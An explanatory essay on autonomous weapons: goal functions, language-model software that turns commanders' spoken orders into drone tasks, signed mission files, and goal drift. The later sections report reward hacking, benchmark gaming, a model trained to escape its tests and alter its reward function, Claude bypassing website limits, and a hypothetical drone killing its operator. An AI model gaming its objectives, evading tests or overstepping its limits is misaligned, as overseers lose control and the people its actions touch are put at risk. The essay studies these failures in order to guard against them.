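A function has one clear advantage over a list of rules. It counts any civilians the aircraft detects, even those no planner knew about, such as the displaced families in the field. But it is no better than the list at handling a kind of harm that nobody included. If the radar stands beside a pumping station that supplies a town, and the function has no term for water, the aircraft will calculate a normal-looking score and nothing will trigger a call for help.

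An example in the 2023 paper shows how difficult a handover can be. Armed drones approach a United Nations compound as refugees are walking towards it. The commander uses a camera drone to avoid shooting down attackers above the refugees, but then loses the picture. She switches the defences to automatic, because they still receive the drone's data and their designers have programmed them not to hit drones above people. The automatic defences are less accurate than a skilled operator, but she can no longer see where the refugees are. If something then happened that the function did not cover, she would have to take over without a picture.

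People can also think of choices that are not on the machine's list. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester quote the physicist David Deutsch, who says that a fixed formula for choosing omits "the creation of new options". The aircraft ranks striking, waiting and breaking off, but the commander might decide to jam the radar or send the country's own aircraft by another route. Aliman and Kester also advise that a machine with built-in uncertainty about moral values should refer the decision to a person. An aircraft without a radio link cannot do that, so its planners would need to give it a safe default, such as breaking off.

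### Why should the commander have to justify an override?

Under TNO's 2019 proposal, anyone who overrides the machine's plans is accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or the military authorities, and may have to justify the decision to the judicial authorities. This makes sense if a commander orders a strike when the aircraft, following its functions, would have broken off. The commander has then replaced the legislature's values with their own, and having to explain the decision may deter a reckless attack.

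Investigating a commander's decision makes much less sense when the commander stops an attack. The commander may have noticed something the formula omits and be carrying out the legal duty to cancel an unlawful attack. If only refusing may lead to an investigation, commanders have a reason to approve attacks. The Patriot crew in 2003 followed their computer's mistaken classification even without such pressure.

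Elands and colleagues want to relieve commanders of moral pressure partly because it can make them too cautious. Caution can lead to deaths on their own side, but it may also save the people in the flats. A better rule would require anyone who uses force that the functions reject to justify it, and would let anyone hold fire without defending that choice in court. Commanders should also have to record why they approved a strike, so that agreeing with the machine is never the easy option.

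The machine's explanation needs to include how close the decision was, because "strike now" on its own sounds like firm advice. At w = 10, striking now scores 6 and waiting scores 5.8. The order reverses if the risk of three deaths is 11 per cent instead of 10, so a commander who knows this has a good reason to wait.

### What researchers have built and tested

In 2019 Elands and colleagues acknowledged that research still had to validate their claims, and announced experiments to find weights from people's choices. The most developed result so far is about cars. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) recruited 89 people on a university campus, most of them students. Each participant saw 24 unavoidable dilemmas for an automated car and chose one of two actions or neither. The options differed in physical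 and psychological harm, the victim's responsibility and age, the legality of the car's action, and damage to the environment.

The team then calculated the weights that best explained the choices. Their model first applies a fixed rule that picks the option in the lower of two bands of physical harm. It uses the weights only when both options fall in the same band, so it combines rules and scores much as TNO's "red line" would.

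The weights predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement between participants was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well below the 0.67 that researchers normally want even for tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues attribute this to moral disagreement rather than careless answering, and their attention checks support them. If people from one campus disagree this much about cars, a single national weight for civilian deaths in war would leave many citizens seriously dissatisfied.

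The experiment also shows a danger in learning values from choices. Participants tended to protect younger people, although they often called this ethically problematic. A function fitted to their choices would include a preference that many of them might reject on reflection. Before anyone used such weights in a weapon, the legislature would at least have to check them against the law.

Gros and colleagues still planned to show people the function's decisions in realistic simulations and ask whether they found them acceptable. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), a paper on robot arms, describes earlier systems that predict the results of actions and choose the least harmful within preset ethical limits. Engineers are therefore already familiar with predicting and scoring the results of actions, though not with the values a weapon would use.

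TNO has become more cautious about where a goal function is useful in military systems. Its 2023 paper describes the wider method as "still heavily under research" and says that a set of rules may be enough for a predictable weapon such as the Goalkeeper, a gun that defends Dutch warships. The paper reserves explicit mathematical models for complex, urgent situations in which people cannot control the system directly. Heijnen and colleagues list the ethical goal function as one of fifteen methods within a larger feedback loop for revising a system's goals, and illustrate it with a car. They warn that people struggle to put their values into words. *Developing moral models for AI systems*, which describes TNO's research programme, names defence as one field of application but reports no test on a weapon.

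Success with cars would be only partial evidence that the method would work for weapons. Road users mostly belong to the society that would set the car's weights, and few of them try to deceive the car. An enemy would try to distort the aircraft's predictions, and therefore the score, for example by hiding civilians from its sensors or setting out decoys that look like them.

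## Turning a commander's spoken or written order into machine tasks

A goal function needs numbers, but commanders give orders in words. Until recently, staff officers and operators turned those words into machine settings by hand. Armed forces now want software to do much of this work, usually with language models, the technology behind chatbots. When an order is incomplete, the software may partly determine what goal the machines receive.

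### The Orchestrator challenge

The United States is trying to buy such software through a competition. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, offered up to $100 million in awards for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". Its partners were the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which continues an earlier effort to buy drones in bulk. DIU (2026) asked for software that turns a commander's intent, given by speech, text or touch, into "machine execution". Frank Donovan, the general who led the warfare group, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

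Most drones now need at least one trained operator each. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, the software DIU is seeking should let one person without special training direct a group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. DIU's sample orders range from placing five craft in a formation to holding position and saving battery unless a threat crosses a certain line.

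Companies compete in rounds called sprints, and any company that fails a round drops out. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg report, describes five phases that begin with software alone and move to real vehicles. Later phases cover sharing information about targets and, finally, "launch to termination".

The competition was supposed to last six months. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. The Pentagon will publish the results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The trade website ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators tested the entries live and assessed whether each one reduced the operator's workload and worked with different vehicles. Neither criterion measures how often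 the software misunderstands an order.

### What one order leaves out

Suppose the commander of the radar mission has five armed drones instead of one aircraft. A supply convoy is due to cross the square, and the radars endanger the helicopters that escort it. The commander tells the orchestrator, "Clear the radars before the convoy arrives." The software, or a person, must fill in at least these details before the drones can act:

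| Missing detail | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| Which radars | All those in the square, or only those within range of the convoy's route |
| What counts as cleared | Destroyed, switched off, or driven out of the area |
| When the convoy arrives | The scheduled time, or the actual time if it is early or late |
| What to do if civilians are near | Wait, attack from another direction, break off, or ask the commander |
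| What to do if time runs out | Stop and report, carry on attacking, or accept more risk in order to finish |

The second row makes the most difference. If "cleared" means destroyed, the drones will hunt every radar lorry, including silent ones. If it means that no radar is working while the helicopters pass, the drones could circle overhead and attack only a radar that switches on. This reading might protect the convoy just as well and kill fewer people.

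The readings also affect one another. Suppose a drone finds a radar beside a block of flats twenty minutes before the convoy is due, and the crew will probably move in half an hour. The order allows the software to treat the deadline as either a fixed rule or a preference. If the deadline is fixed, the software must strike beside the flats or break off, but if it is a preference, the software can wait.

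### From sound to a structured task

The first step is to turn speech into text. If a speech recogniser misses "steer" and "of" in "steer clear of the radars", an order to avoid the radars becomes an order to clear them. Typing prevents this, but soldiers in combat often need their hands and eyes for other things.

A language model then turns the text into a structured task, a record with fixed fields that other software can use. The system in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) uses four fields: the action, the drone or team that should perform it, details such as a location, and the model's confidence score. If the action isn't on a list of thirteen, such as "survey" or "land", the software marks it as unknown.

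They tested this system with computer-generated voices in eleven accents, with and without background noise. To imitate a tired operator, they left the drone's name out of some commands, and they garbled a few harmless commands into critical ones.

| Result over 10,000 runs | Clean audio | Noisy audio |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | 91.5% | 84.6% |
| Right drone or team | 75.4% | 70.4% |
| Both right | 70.5% | 62.9% |
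| Critical commands carried out in error | 7.4% | 15.3% |

These figures are for the better of two versions of the software, which corrects likely mishearings such as "drone too" for "drone two". Without that correction, the software got both parts right in only 50.6 per cent of cases, even with clean audio.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often a weapon would go wrong. The researchers added faults on purpose and used a small model, and even people found some of the artificial voices hard to understand. None of the thirteen actions was an attack. A larger model would probably make fewer errors, but frightened people shouting over gunfire might cause more.

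The model confused "abort", which sends a drone home or makes it land, with "suspend", which makes it hover and wait. An operator who shouts "stop what you are doing" could mean either. However good the microphone is, this error would matter for weapons, because an armed drone that only suspends its task is still above the target and may resume the attack.

Engineers can add a check on the model's output. In *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026), a language model arranges permitted actions into a behaviour tree, a branching plan of actions and conditions for a swarm of robots. A separate program, the parser, rejects any plan that has the wrong format or contains an action not on the approved list. In a test on 50 commands, the parser accepted 72 per cent of the plans when the model received no worked examples and 98 per cent when it received two.

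The 98 per cent figure measures whether the plans could run, not whether they matched what the user meant. If "wait" and "attack" are both on the list, the parser will accept a plan that swaps them. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) found, in a small number of trials, that drones completed more missions when their language models produced more valid commands, but an armed drone could complete the wrong mission using only valid commands.

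### Dividing the work and applying the limits

The orchestrator next divides the task among the vehicles, which can change the encoded goal. If two of the five drones have radio seekers and three have only cameras, assigning a radar to a camera drone changes the target criteria from "transmits like a radar" to "looks like a radar lorry". AI Spectrum India, a news site, reports that DIU wants the software to choose actions from "platform playbooks" for the different vehicles. If a drone's playbook includes no way to make a radar stop transmitting, that drone can only "clear" the radar by destroying it.

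Some systems translate the order more than once. The Fury Orchestrator, made by the American company Scout AI, gives each vehicle its own task in natural language and adjusts the plan as the situation changes, according to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*. In company footage that NextGen Defense describes, the system confirmed the human orders before it sent out ground vehicles and drones. One drone then attacked the target while another watched and produced a report. Confirming the order at the start cannot catch a condition that the software drops later, when it rewords the order for an individual drone.

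The software must also combine the order with limits that the commander may not have mentioned. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when such limits are unclear. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a folder, and made versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They then ran five language models with four control programs, 20,160 times in all.

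| Unclear part of the instruction | Change in tasks completed | Change in runs that obeyed the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Down 57.2 percentage points | Most runs still obeyed |
| Constraints | Down 2.1 percentage points | Down 73.0 percentage points |

An unclear goal often stops the software, which someone will notice. When a constraint is unclear, the software usually completes the task but violates the constraint, so the result can look like a success.

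These models handled files, not weapons, and Huang and colleagues counted breaches of rules that the models had never received. The test was therefore harsh on the models, but a commander who assumes everyone knows about the 300-metre rule would put a model in much the same position. A better model might guess that such a rule exists, but it could not know the distance. It is safer to load the rules of engagement and the no-strike list separately from the order, using a version that people have approved, and to apply them to every task as fixed rules, so that they still hold when a hurried commander forgets to mention them.

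### Read-back, authorisation and the log

Before any machine acts, the software can read its interpretation of the order back to the commander. The read-back should include the details the software has added, because repeating the original words would confirm only that it received them correctly. For example, it might say "destroy up to five radar lorries of two listed types inside the square by 14:00, hold fire if civilians are within 300 metres, and report any radar that is left". A commander who only wanted the radars silent would see from the word "destroy" that the software had misinterpreted the order.

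The software should generate the read-back from the structured task itself, preferably using fixed sentence templates. If a language model summarises the order instead, the summary may be right even when the task is wrong. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) adds that identical inputs to a language model can produce different swarm behaviour, so an order that worked before may not work again. A commander therefore needs to approve one particular structured task, which the software must not regenerate after approval.

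The system that Ameri and colleagues propose carries out an ordinary command if the model's confidence is high enough, but always requires confirmation for a critical one, such as aborting a mission. Confirming an abort is sensible for a survey drone, since a misheard "abort" wastes a flight. A weapon, however, should require confirmation for an attack but not for an order to stop, because if the radio link fails between the word "abort" and the confirmation, the drone may go on to strike. Without that confirmation, a misheard word will sometimes end a mission that should have continued.

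An order is authorised only if the person who gave it had the right to give it. "Clear the radars" might come from a transport officer who is responsible for the convoy and expects someone else to decide how to deal with the radars. If software treats those words as permission to kill, it turns a request into an attack order. In *Team Players*, a February 2026 article on the Orchestrator, Strachan argues that people must define any delegated authority clearly and be able to withdraw it, and that the software should never infer it.

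Strachan also warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model processes. An enemy might broadcast a false order, hoping the model will read it along with other intercepted messages. The software therefore needs proof of who sent an order, such as a secret digital key, which nobody can supply just by writing convincing text.

AI Spectrum India reports that DIU also asked for logs for human oversight and review. The log should contain the original recording, the transcript, every version of the task, the read-back and the approval. If it contained only the final task, investigators would see that the commander approved destroying five radars, but not that the software had chosen the word "destroy".

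### Can a translator stay out of targeting?

Some of the companies in the competition say or suggest that their language models only translate orders. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would turn commanders' speech into digital instructions for the drones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*. They said it would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or deciding on targets. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's involvement "cursory" and said that two partners had chosen to use its open-source model. A graphic in one of the partners' bids shows the model between the human operator and the machines.

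Anthropic drew a similar line in an unsuccessful bid. According to NDTV, Anthropic's model Claude would have translated the commander's intent and coordinated the drones, but not selected targets or made decisions about weapons. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, SpaceX and xAI, whose bid the Pentagon accepted, are reportedly working on the whole project. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they wanted to limit generative AI to translation.

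This division works for a complete order. One of the Pentagon's examples, an order for a group of uncrewed boats to move five kilometres east, leaves little to interpret. But "Clear the radars" doesn't specify which radars to attack or what to do to them, and a drone needs both details to carry out the order. A model that fills in those details helps set the target criteria, even if it has no authority to fire.

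Language models fill in such details readily, and often well. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models followed building instructions from a speaker who left out details that the context made clear. They completed the instructions as intended in 88.8 to 98 per cent of cases. With a second speaker, who meant the words more literally, the models still leaned towards the reading that seemed plausible from context. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses the same ability deliberately. Given the instruction "Stay away" and a recording of a robot arm moving away from a table, a language model can infer that it means "Stay away from the table". A model would make the same kind of inference to work out which radars a commander means, but a wrong answer could kill people.

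One way to stop software from setting goals while it translates an order is to make it leave any gaps for a person to fill. This depends on the software recognising the gaps. *CLARA* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands, and that prompting them to ask for clarification produced results closer to what users wanted. Training helps too. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, so it missed about one in seven. The instructions did not involve weapons, but that miss rate would be far too high for attack orders.

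Designers could add a simpler check that does not depend on the model's judgement. Each field of an attack task would have to show its source, either words in the order or a default that a named officer had approved, and ordinary software would block any task with an unsourced value. If the approved default for "clear" were "keep off the air", the people who wrote the default would have set that part of the goal. The model would still have to decide whether the default applied to this order, so the commander would still need the read-back.

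Even the people involved in a test can differ on whether a person or a machine chose the targets. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of a test in which one drone led three others against simulated tanks. The narrator said that the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. A claim that a language model only translates a commander's order likewise needs to be checked against each field of the resulting task.

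### Comparison with a human subordinate

Commanders also give incomplete orders to people, and commander's intent exists partly for that reason. An officer who receives the order about the radars has probably attended the briefing and knows that the helicopters are the concern. The officer has learned from years of shared training what "clear" usually means in that force, and can ask if the order is still unclear. Soldiers must refuse an order that is plainly unlawful, and a court can punish those who obey one.

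Even people misinterpret orders. At Balaclava in 1854, the British commander, Lord Raglan, ordered his cavalry to stop the enemy carrying away "the guns". He could see which guns he meant from his hill, but the cavalry's commander, down in the valley, could not. When he asked the messenger which guns, the messenger waved an arm vaguely, and the Light Brigade charged the wrong ones and suffered heavy losses. A machine that interprets orders should therefore be compared with ordinary officers under pressure, not with a perfect subordinate.

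Staff can give software some of the same background by loading the operation's written orders into it, including the commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) argues that a machine can build a working model of the mission, its objectives and its constraints. When an event occurs that nobody had programmed for, the ground vehicle in the paper's example chooses actions that fit the intent. But the machine cannot trust its commander as a soldier does, and people must first encode the intent in a form it can use, which is another translation with the same gaps to fill.

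Robots can also look for missing information themselves. Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, built a system that forms hypotheses about what a vague task requires and tests them as the robot explores. Its success rate was about three times that of methods that only built a map and then searched it. This is an advance for a robot that has to find something in an unfamiliar building. But an armed drone that worked out what counts as success would be choosing among the possible meanings of "cleared" without the commander.

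Refusal is harder to reproduce. *CommandSwarm* filters out unsafe commands before the model plans anything, but Majeed and Majid did not test the filter separately. Nearly every attack order is unsafe in the everyday sense, and whether it is lawful depends on facts the order may not include, such as who lives beside the radar.

Asking the commander questions conflicts with two aims of the Orchestrator. Each question adds to the workload that the software is supposed to reduce, and one operator may be directing dozens of vehicles. DIU's guidance requires the software to keep working when communications fail, so it may not be able to reach anyone to ask. The guidance also tells designers to show operators realistically what communications they have, "preventing false assumptions of control". For the radar mission, the software has to ask its questions before launch, while the commander can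 still answer them.

The software also has to ask about the right things. Huang and colleagues estimated that answers to their models' questions would have allowed much of the unfinished work to be completed but would not have prevented most breaches of the constraints. A model is unlikely to ask about a limit if nothing in the order suggests one exists. An experienced officer would ask about the town even though the commander never mentioned it. Designers can copy that habit by requiring the software to ask about civilians for every attack order, including those that seem clear.

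## Keeping the goal unchanged while the weapon operates

Once the aircraft in the radar mission has taken off, its feedback loop will pursue whatever goal is stored on board. The goal-control mechanism that Verdiesen suggests as an option in block 8 would have to protect that goal from changes during the flight.

Control of the goal can fail in three ways after launch:

| Failure | Example in the radar mission | Main protection |
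|---|---|---|
| Someone without authority changes the goal | The enemy sends a false order to search a different square | Proof of who sent each change |
| The system changes the goal | The recogniser keeps learning in flight and starts to accept fuel lorries as radars | Settings that the software on board cannot alter |
| The stored goal stays the same, but the system pursues something else | The aircraft dives at generators, which stood beside the radars in training | Training and tests that separate the two |

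Engineers can do a great deal about the first two with methods that banks and telephone makers already use, but nobody has an equally dependable method for the third.

### Signing the mission file

An authenticated mission file carries a digital signature, which works like this:

1. Planners finish the file, which contains the target criteria, the square, the times and the cap on attacks. A program reduces it to a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the file.
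2. The commander signs the hash with a secret key, for example on a smart card.
3. The aircraft holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one. It calculates the hash again and does not arm itself unless the signature fits.
4. It repeats the check before each attack, in case a fault or an intruder has altered the file since take-off.

The file also needs a mission number, the aircraft's identity and a version number. Without them, an enemy could record a genuine order and resend it a week later, and the signature would still be valid.

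Elands and colleagues suggest that secure communication technology such as blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, might stop malicious people from interfering with the ethical goal function. Such a record could help outsiders confirm which version a legislature published. But an aircraft out of radio contact cannot consult a shared record, so it would still need a signature it can check by itself.

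A valid signature shows that the key holder approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the criteria may still be unsound.

### Who may amend it

Armed forces also have to decide who may change a mission. A sensible rule would make it easier to narrow a mission than to widen it. Any duty officer might be allowed to remove a type of target, bring forward the end time or order the aircraft to stop. Only the commander who signed the original file, or a successor named in it, could add a type of target or extend the time, and only within the rules of engagement. The aircraft could require a second officer's signature for such additions and extensions, much as Arkin's governor protects its long-term rules with two keys.

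Stop orders also need a signature, or the enemy could broadcast fake ones. But more people should be able to sign stop orders than extensions, because a mistaken stop usually wastes one flight, while a mistaken extension can kill people whom the original order protected.

A change that seems to narrow the weapon's goal can increase the risk to civilians. If an officer removes the empty eastern half of the square, the aircraft will spend all its remaining time over the town in the western half. Staff therefore need to repeat the estimate of civilian harm before sending the aircraft even a smaller search area.

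### Settings that the machine cannot alter

TNO's rule is that a system must not change its own goal function, and drafts in the United Nations talks also deal with changes to mission parameters. Engineers can enforce TNO's rule by letting the planning software read the goal but not change it. If they store the goal in memory that can only be rewritten through a cable on the ground, people cannot amend the mission in flight either. A compromise is a small separate program that accepts signed changes from people and none from the planner.

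An experiment by Anthropic shows why the barrier should not depend on the software's good behaviour. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company found flaws such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings in more than 10 per cent of its models' training environments. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that a model could exploit for reward. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment, attacked other systems and altered its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did anything comparable.

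A radar seeker could not do any of this, because it cannot write and run new code, but software that plans for a whole group of drones might. For such software, an instruction not to change its goal is much weaker protection than hardware that makes the change impossible.

The file is also only part of the encoded goal. It may list "radar lorry, type 2", but the numbers inside the recogniser determine which objects count as one. If those numbers change in flight, the target criteria change too, even though the file stays the same. Locked learning prevents this by freezing the recogniser before take-off. The aircraft then cannot adapt if the enemy disguises its lorries, but engineers can use the pictures it brings back to retrain the recogniser and test it before the next flight.

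Planning software can also drop a condition when it rewords an order, so the final check before an attack should use the signed file rather than the software's latest version of the task.

### When the radio link fails

Suppose the aircraft's file authorises attacks from 12:00 to 14:00. At 12:40 the commander learns about the displaced families in the field and sends a second version that excludes the field, and the aircraft confirms receipt. At 12:50 the radio link fails. At 13:10 the government agrees to a ceasefire that begins at 13:30. The commander sends a third version that ends the mission at 13:30, but the aircraft never receives it.

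The second version remains in force on board because it is the last authenticated version the aircraft received. At 13:40 the aircraft would still strike a radar and break the ceasefire, although nobody has tampered with its goal and the software has not altered it. The encoded goal stayed the same when the commander's intended goal changed, which is a drawback of every measure that keeps a goal fixed.

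If the link had failed a little earlier, the commander might not know which version the aircraft was following, because the second version could have arrived while its confirmation was lost. Having each side confirm the other's confirmations does not help, because the last message can always get lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

It helps to separate the goal from the authority to attack. After its authority lapses, the aircraft can keep its goal in memory and continue recording the positions of radars as it flies home, without attacking them.

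Authority could lapse at 14:00, but then nobody can cancel an attack for the last 70 minutes. If it lapses as soon as the link fails, the enemy can disarm the aircraft with a jammer. A renewable authority is a compromise between the two. It might last ten minutes and restart each time the aircraft receives a signed message from the ground.

A rough calculation shows what this gains. Assume that something happens about once in ten hours, at random, that would make the commander cancel or change the mission. That is a rate r of 0.1 per hour, and over t hours:

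chance of at least one such event = 1 − e^(−rt)

over 10 minutes: 1 − e^(−0.1 × 10/60) ≈ 1.7 per cent

over 70 minutes: 1 − e^(−0.1 × 70/60) ≈ 11 per cent

The right period depends on how quickly the facts behind the order go out of date, not on how much fuel the aircraft carries. Over empty sea, an hour may be reasonable. Over inhabited land, or while diplomats are negotiating a ceasefire, even ten minutes may be too long. A ten-minute limit has a considerable military disadvantage, because jamming would stop the aircraft's attacks once the limit expired. Before launch, someone has to accept either that disadvantage or the risk to the people in the square.

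If the aircraft relies on satellite signals to tell when its authority expires, an enemy who can fake those signals may be able to prolong that authority or cut it short. It is safer to count the minutes since take-off on an internal clock, and to end the aircraft's authority when it reaches the time limit, the edge of the square or the cap on attacks, whichever comes first.

A signed recall order works only while the aircraft has a communications link. Without a link, an aircraft that can land should disarm its weapons and return by itself. Many loitering munitions cannot land, but they can destroy themselves or self-deactivate, which means making the warhead unable to explode. Self-deactivation is usually safer over a town, although it leaves explosives in the wreck.

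The 1996 protocol on landmines, part of a United Nations weapons convention, sets numerical standards for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. At most 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must deactivate the rest, so that no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in only 1 per cent of cases:

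0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The multiplication is valid only if the same fault cannot disable both mechanisms. On the radar aircraft, the timer that disarms the warhead should therefore not run on the computer that chooses the targets.

### Meeting the letter of the goal

An aircraft can pass every check on its file and still do the wrong thing through specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective but not its purpose. For example, engineers might train the aircraft in a simulator that counts a radar as destroyed when its signal stops. The software might then learn to raise its score without destroying any radars, by flying low over the crews and alarming them into switching the radars off.

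In 2016, OpenAI described a well-known early case from a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the trained program drove in circles hitting the same few targets without finishing the race. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

More recent evidence comes mainly from AI agents that write software. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 recorded runs in which an agent had passed its test. Language models judged each run. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut or misrepresented its work, in a way that affected its grade or was meant to. A common shortcut was to find the official solution in a project's stored history. On one set of programming tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks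 with a violation rose steeply and then fell:

| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The percentages are not an exact ranking, because a task counted if even one successful attempt involved a violation, and the models did not all have the same access to networks and project histories. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but this does not fully explain the fall in Anthropic's rate, since Fable 5 had a rate of 67 per cent on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Gaming therefore does not necessarily increase as models become more capable, but a developer cannot assume that the next model will game less than the last.

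The rate also depends on the task. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI's o3 gamed 30.4 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7 per cent on another, possibly because it could see how the first set was scored. In *Coding or Cheating?*, a November 2026 experiment with eight models and twenty tasks, more models tended to try cheating on the harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates between 0 and 13.9 per cent across models. If weapon software behaves similarly, easy trials, such as those with a few conspicuous radars on open ground, would be the least likely to reveal a problem.

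In the repairs that Luo and colleagues studied, blocking the recorded shortcut was not always enough, because an agent could reach the same hidden information by another route. They therefore had agents attempt the repaired tasks again and judged the new runs. The engineers of the radar aircraft would need to do the same, because if they changed the rule so that a signal had to stop for ten minutes, the software might learn to circle over the crew for that long.

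### Learning a different goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the character still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

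The score in this game was correct, and the CoinRun program scored badly on it once the coin moved. The failure therefore differs from specification gaming, in which a system scores well on a flawed objective, and a better-written mission file would not have prevented it.

More varied training did help. When just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins, the program went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the program could find coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth.

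However, a small share of revealing cases is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of the training mazes. The share needed was also about 10 per cent in a second game, and about 1 per cent in a third.

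Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the generator lorry stands apart from the radar in only 2 of every 1,000 training scenes. An aircraft that has learned to attack generators instead of radars then fails in at most 0.2 per cent of scenes, so training that stops within 0.2 per cent of the best possible score could still produce that aircraft.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a remedy that looks for scenes with high regret, defined as:

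regret = best achievable score − score actually achieved

The generator-seeking aircraft has high regret wherever the two lorries stand apart, so the method would present such scenes more often until the aircraft learned to attack radars. In the cheese maze, every version tested worked when only 1 per cent of the original mazes were revealing. But in a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the best achievable score badly. The method also cannot use scenes the simulator never produces, so somebody has to set up the simulator to allow generators without radars.

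Retraining may leave traces of an old goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, then retrained 96 of them on the same object or a different one. They then placed each agent in mazes with 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for shapes or colours that the second goal did not include. An aircraft trained to attack tanks and then retrained to attack radars might still favour tracked vehicles, even though its file lists only radars.

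These experiments used simple games. Software that only matches radio signals is unlikely to develop such preferences, so the results are more relevant to weapons that learn from pictures or practise tactics in simulators.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

General-purpose AI agents, which carry out computer tasks for users, have shown related problems on real systems. Anthropic reported that Claude had worked around website restrictions and submitted real forms during tests and internal use, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes Anthropic as saying the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

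The report shows that an agent can keep its assigned task and still break the limits on how to do it. It concerns general-purpose agents, not weapons, and does not show how often a weapon would behave like this. In an earlier investigation of more serious incidents, Anthropic named one of the causes "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

Anthropic responded with both changes to training and outside barriers. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company is fixing or removing training environments that rewarded workarounds, and that it said alignment training alone may not be enough. The company also restricted live internet access during its own tests. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had described a program that detects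 when an agent tries to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar monitor in a weapon's feedback loop could still block an attack after the radio link was lost, but it couldn't alert anyone.

### The 2023 story of the drone and its operator

The best-known example of a weapon gaming its goal is a hypothetical scenario. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about an AI drone that had to find and destroy enemy air defences. In Stratton and Kehrt's account, a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission for a strike, and the drone killed the operator for preventing it from destroying targets.

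Many people shared this story as the result of a real simulation. In the conference organiser's correction of 2 June, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military (Full Fact, *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*). An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation (Task & Purpose, *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*). Hamilton still considered the scenario possible (Tuquero, 2023, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*).

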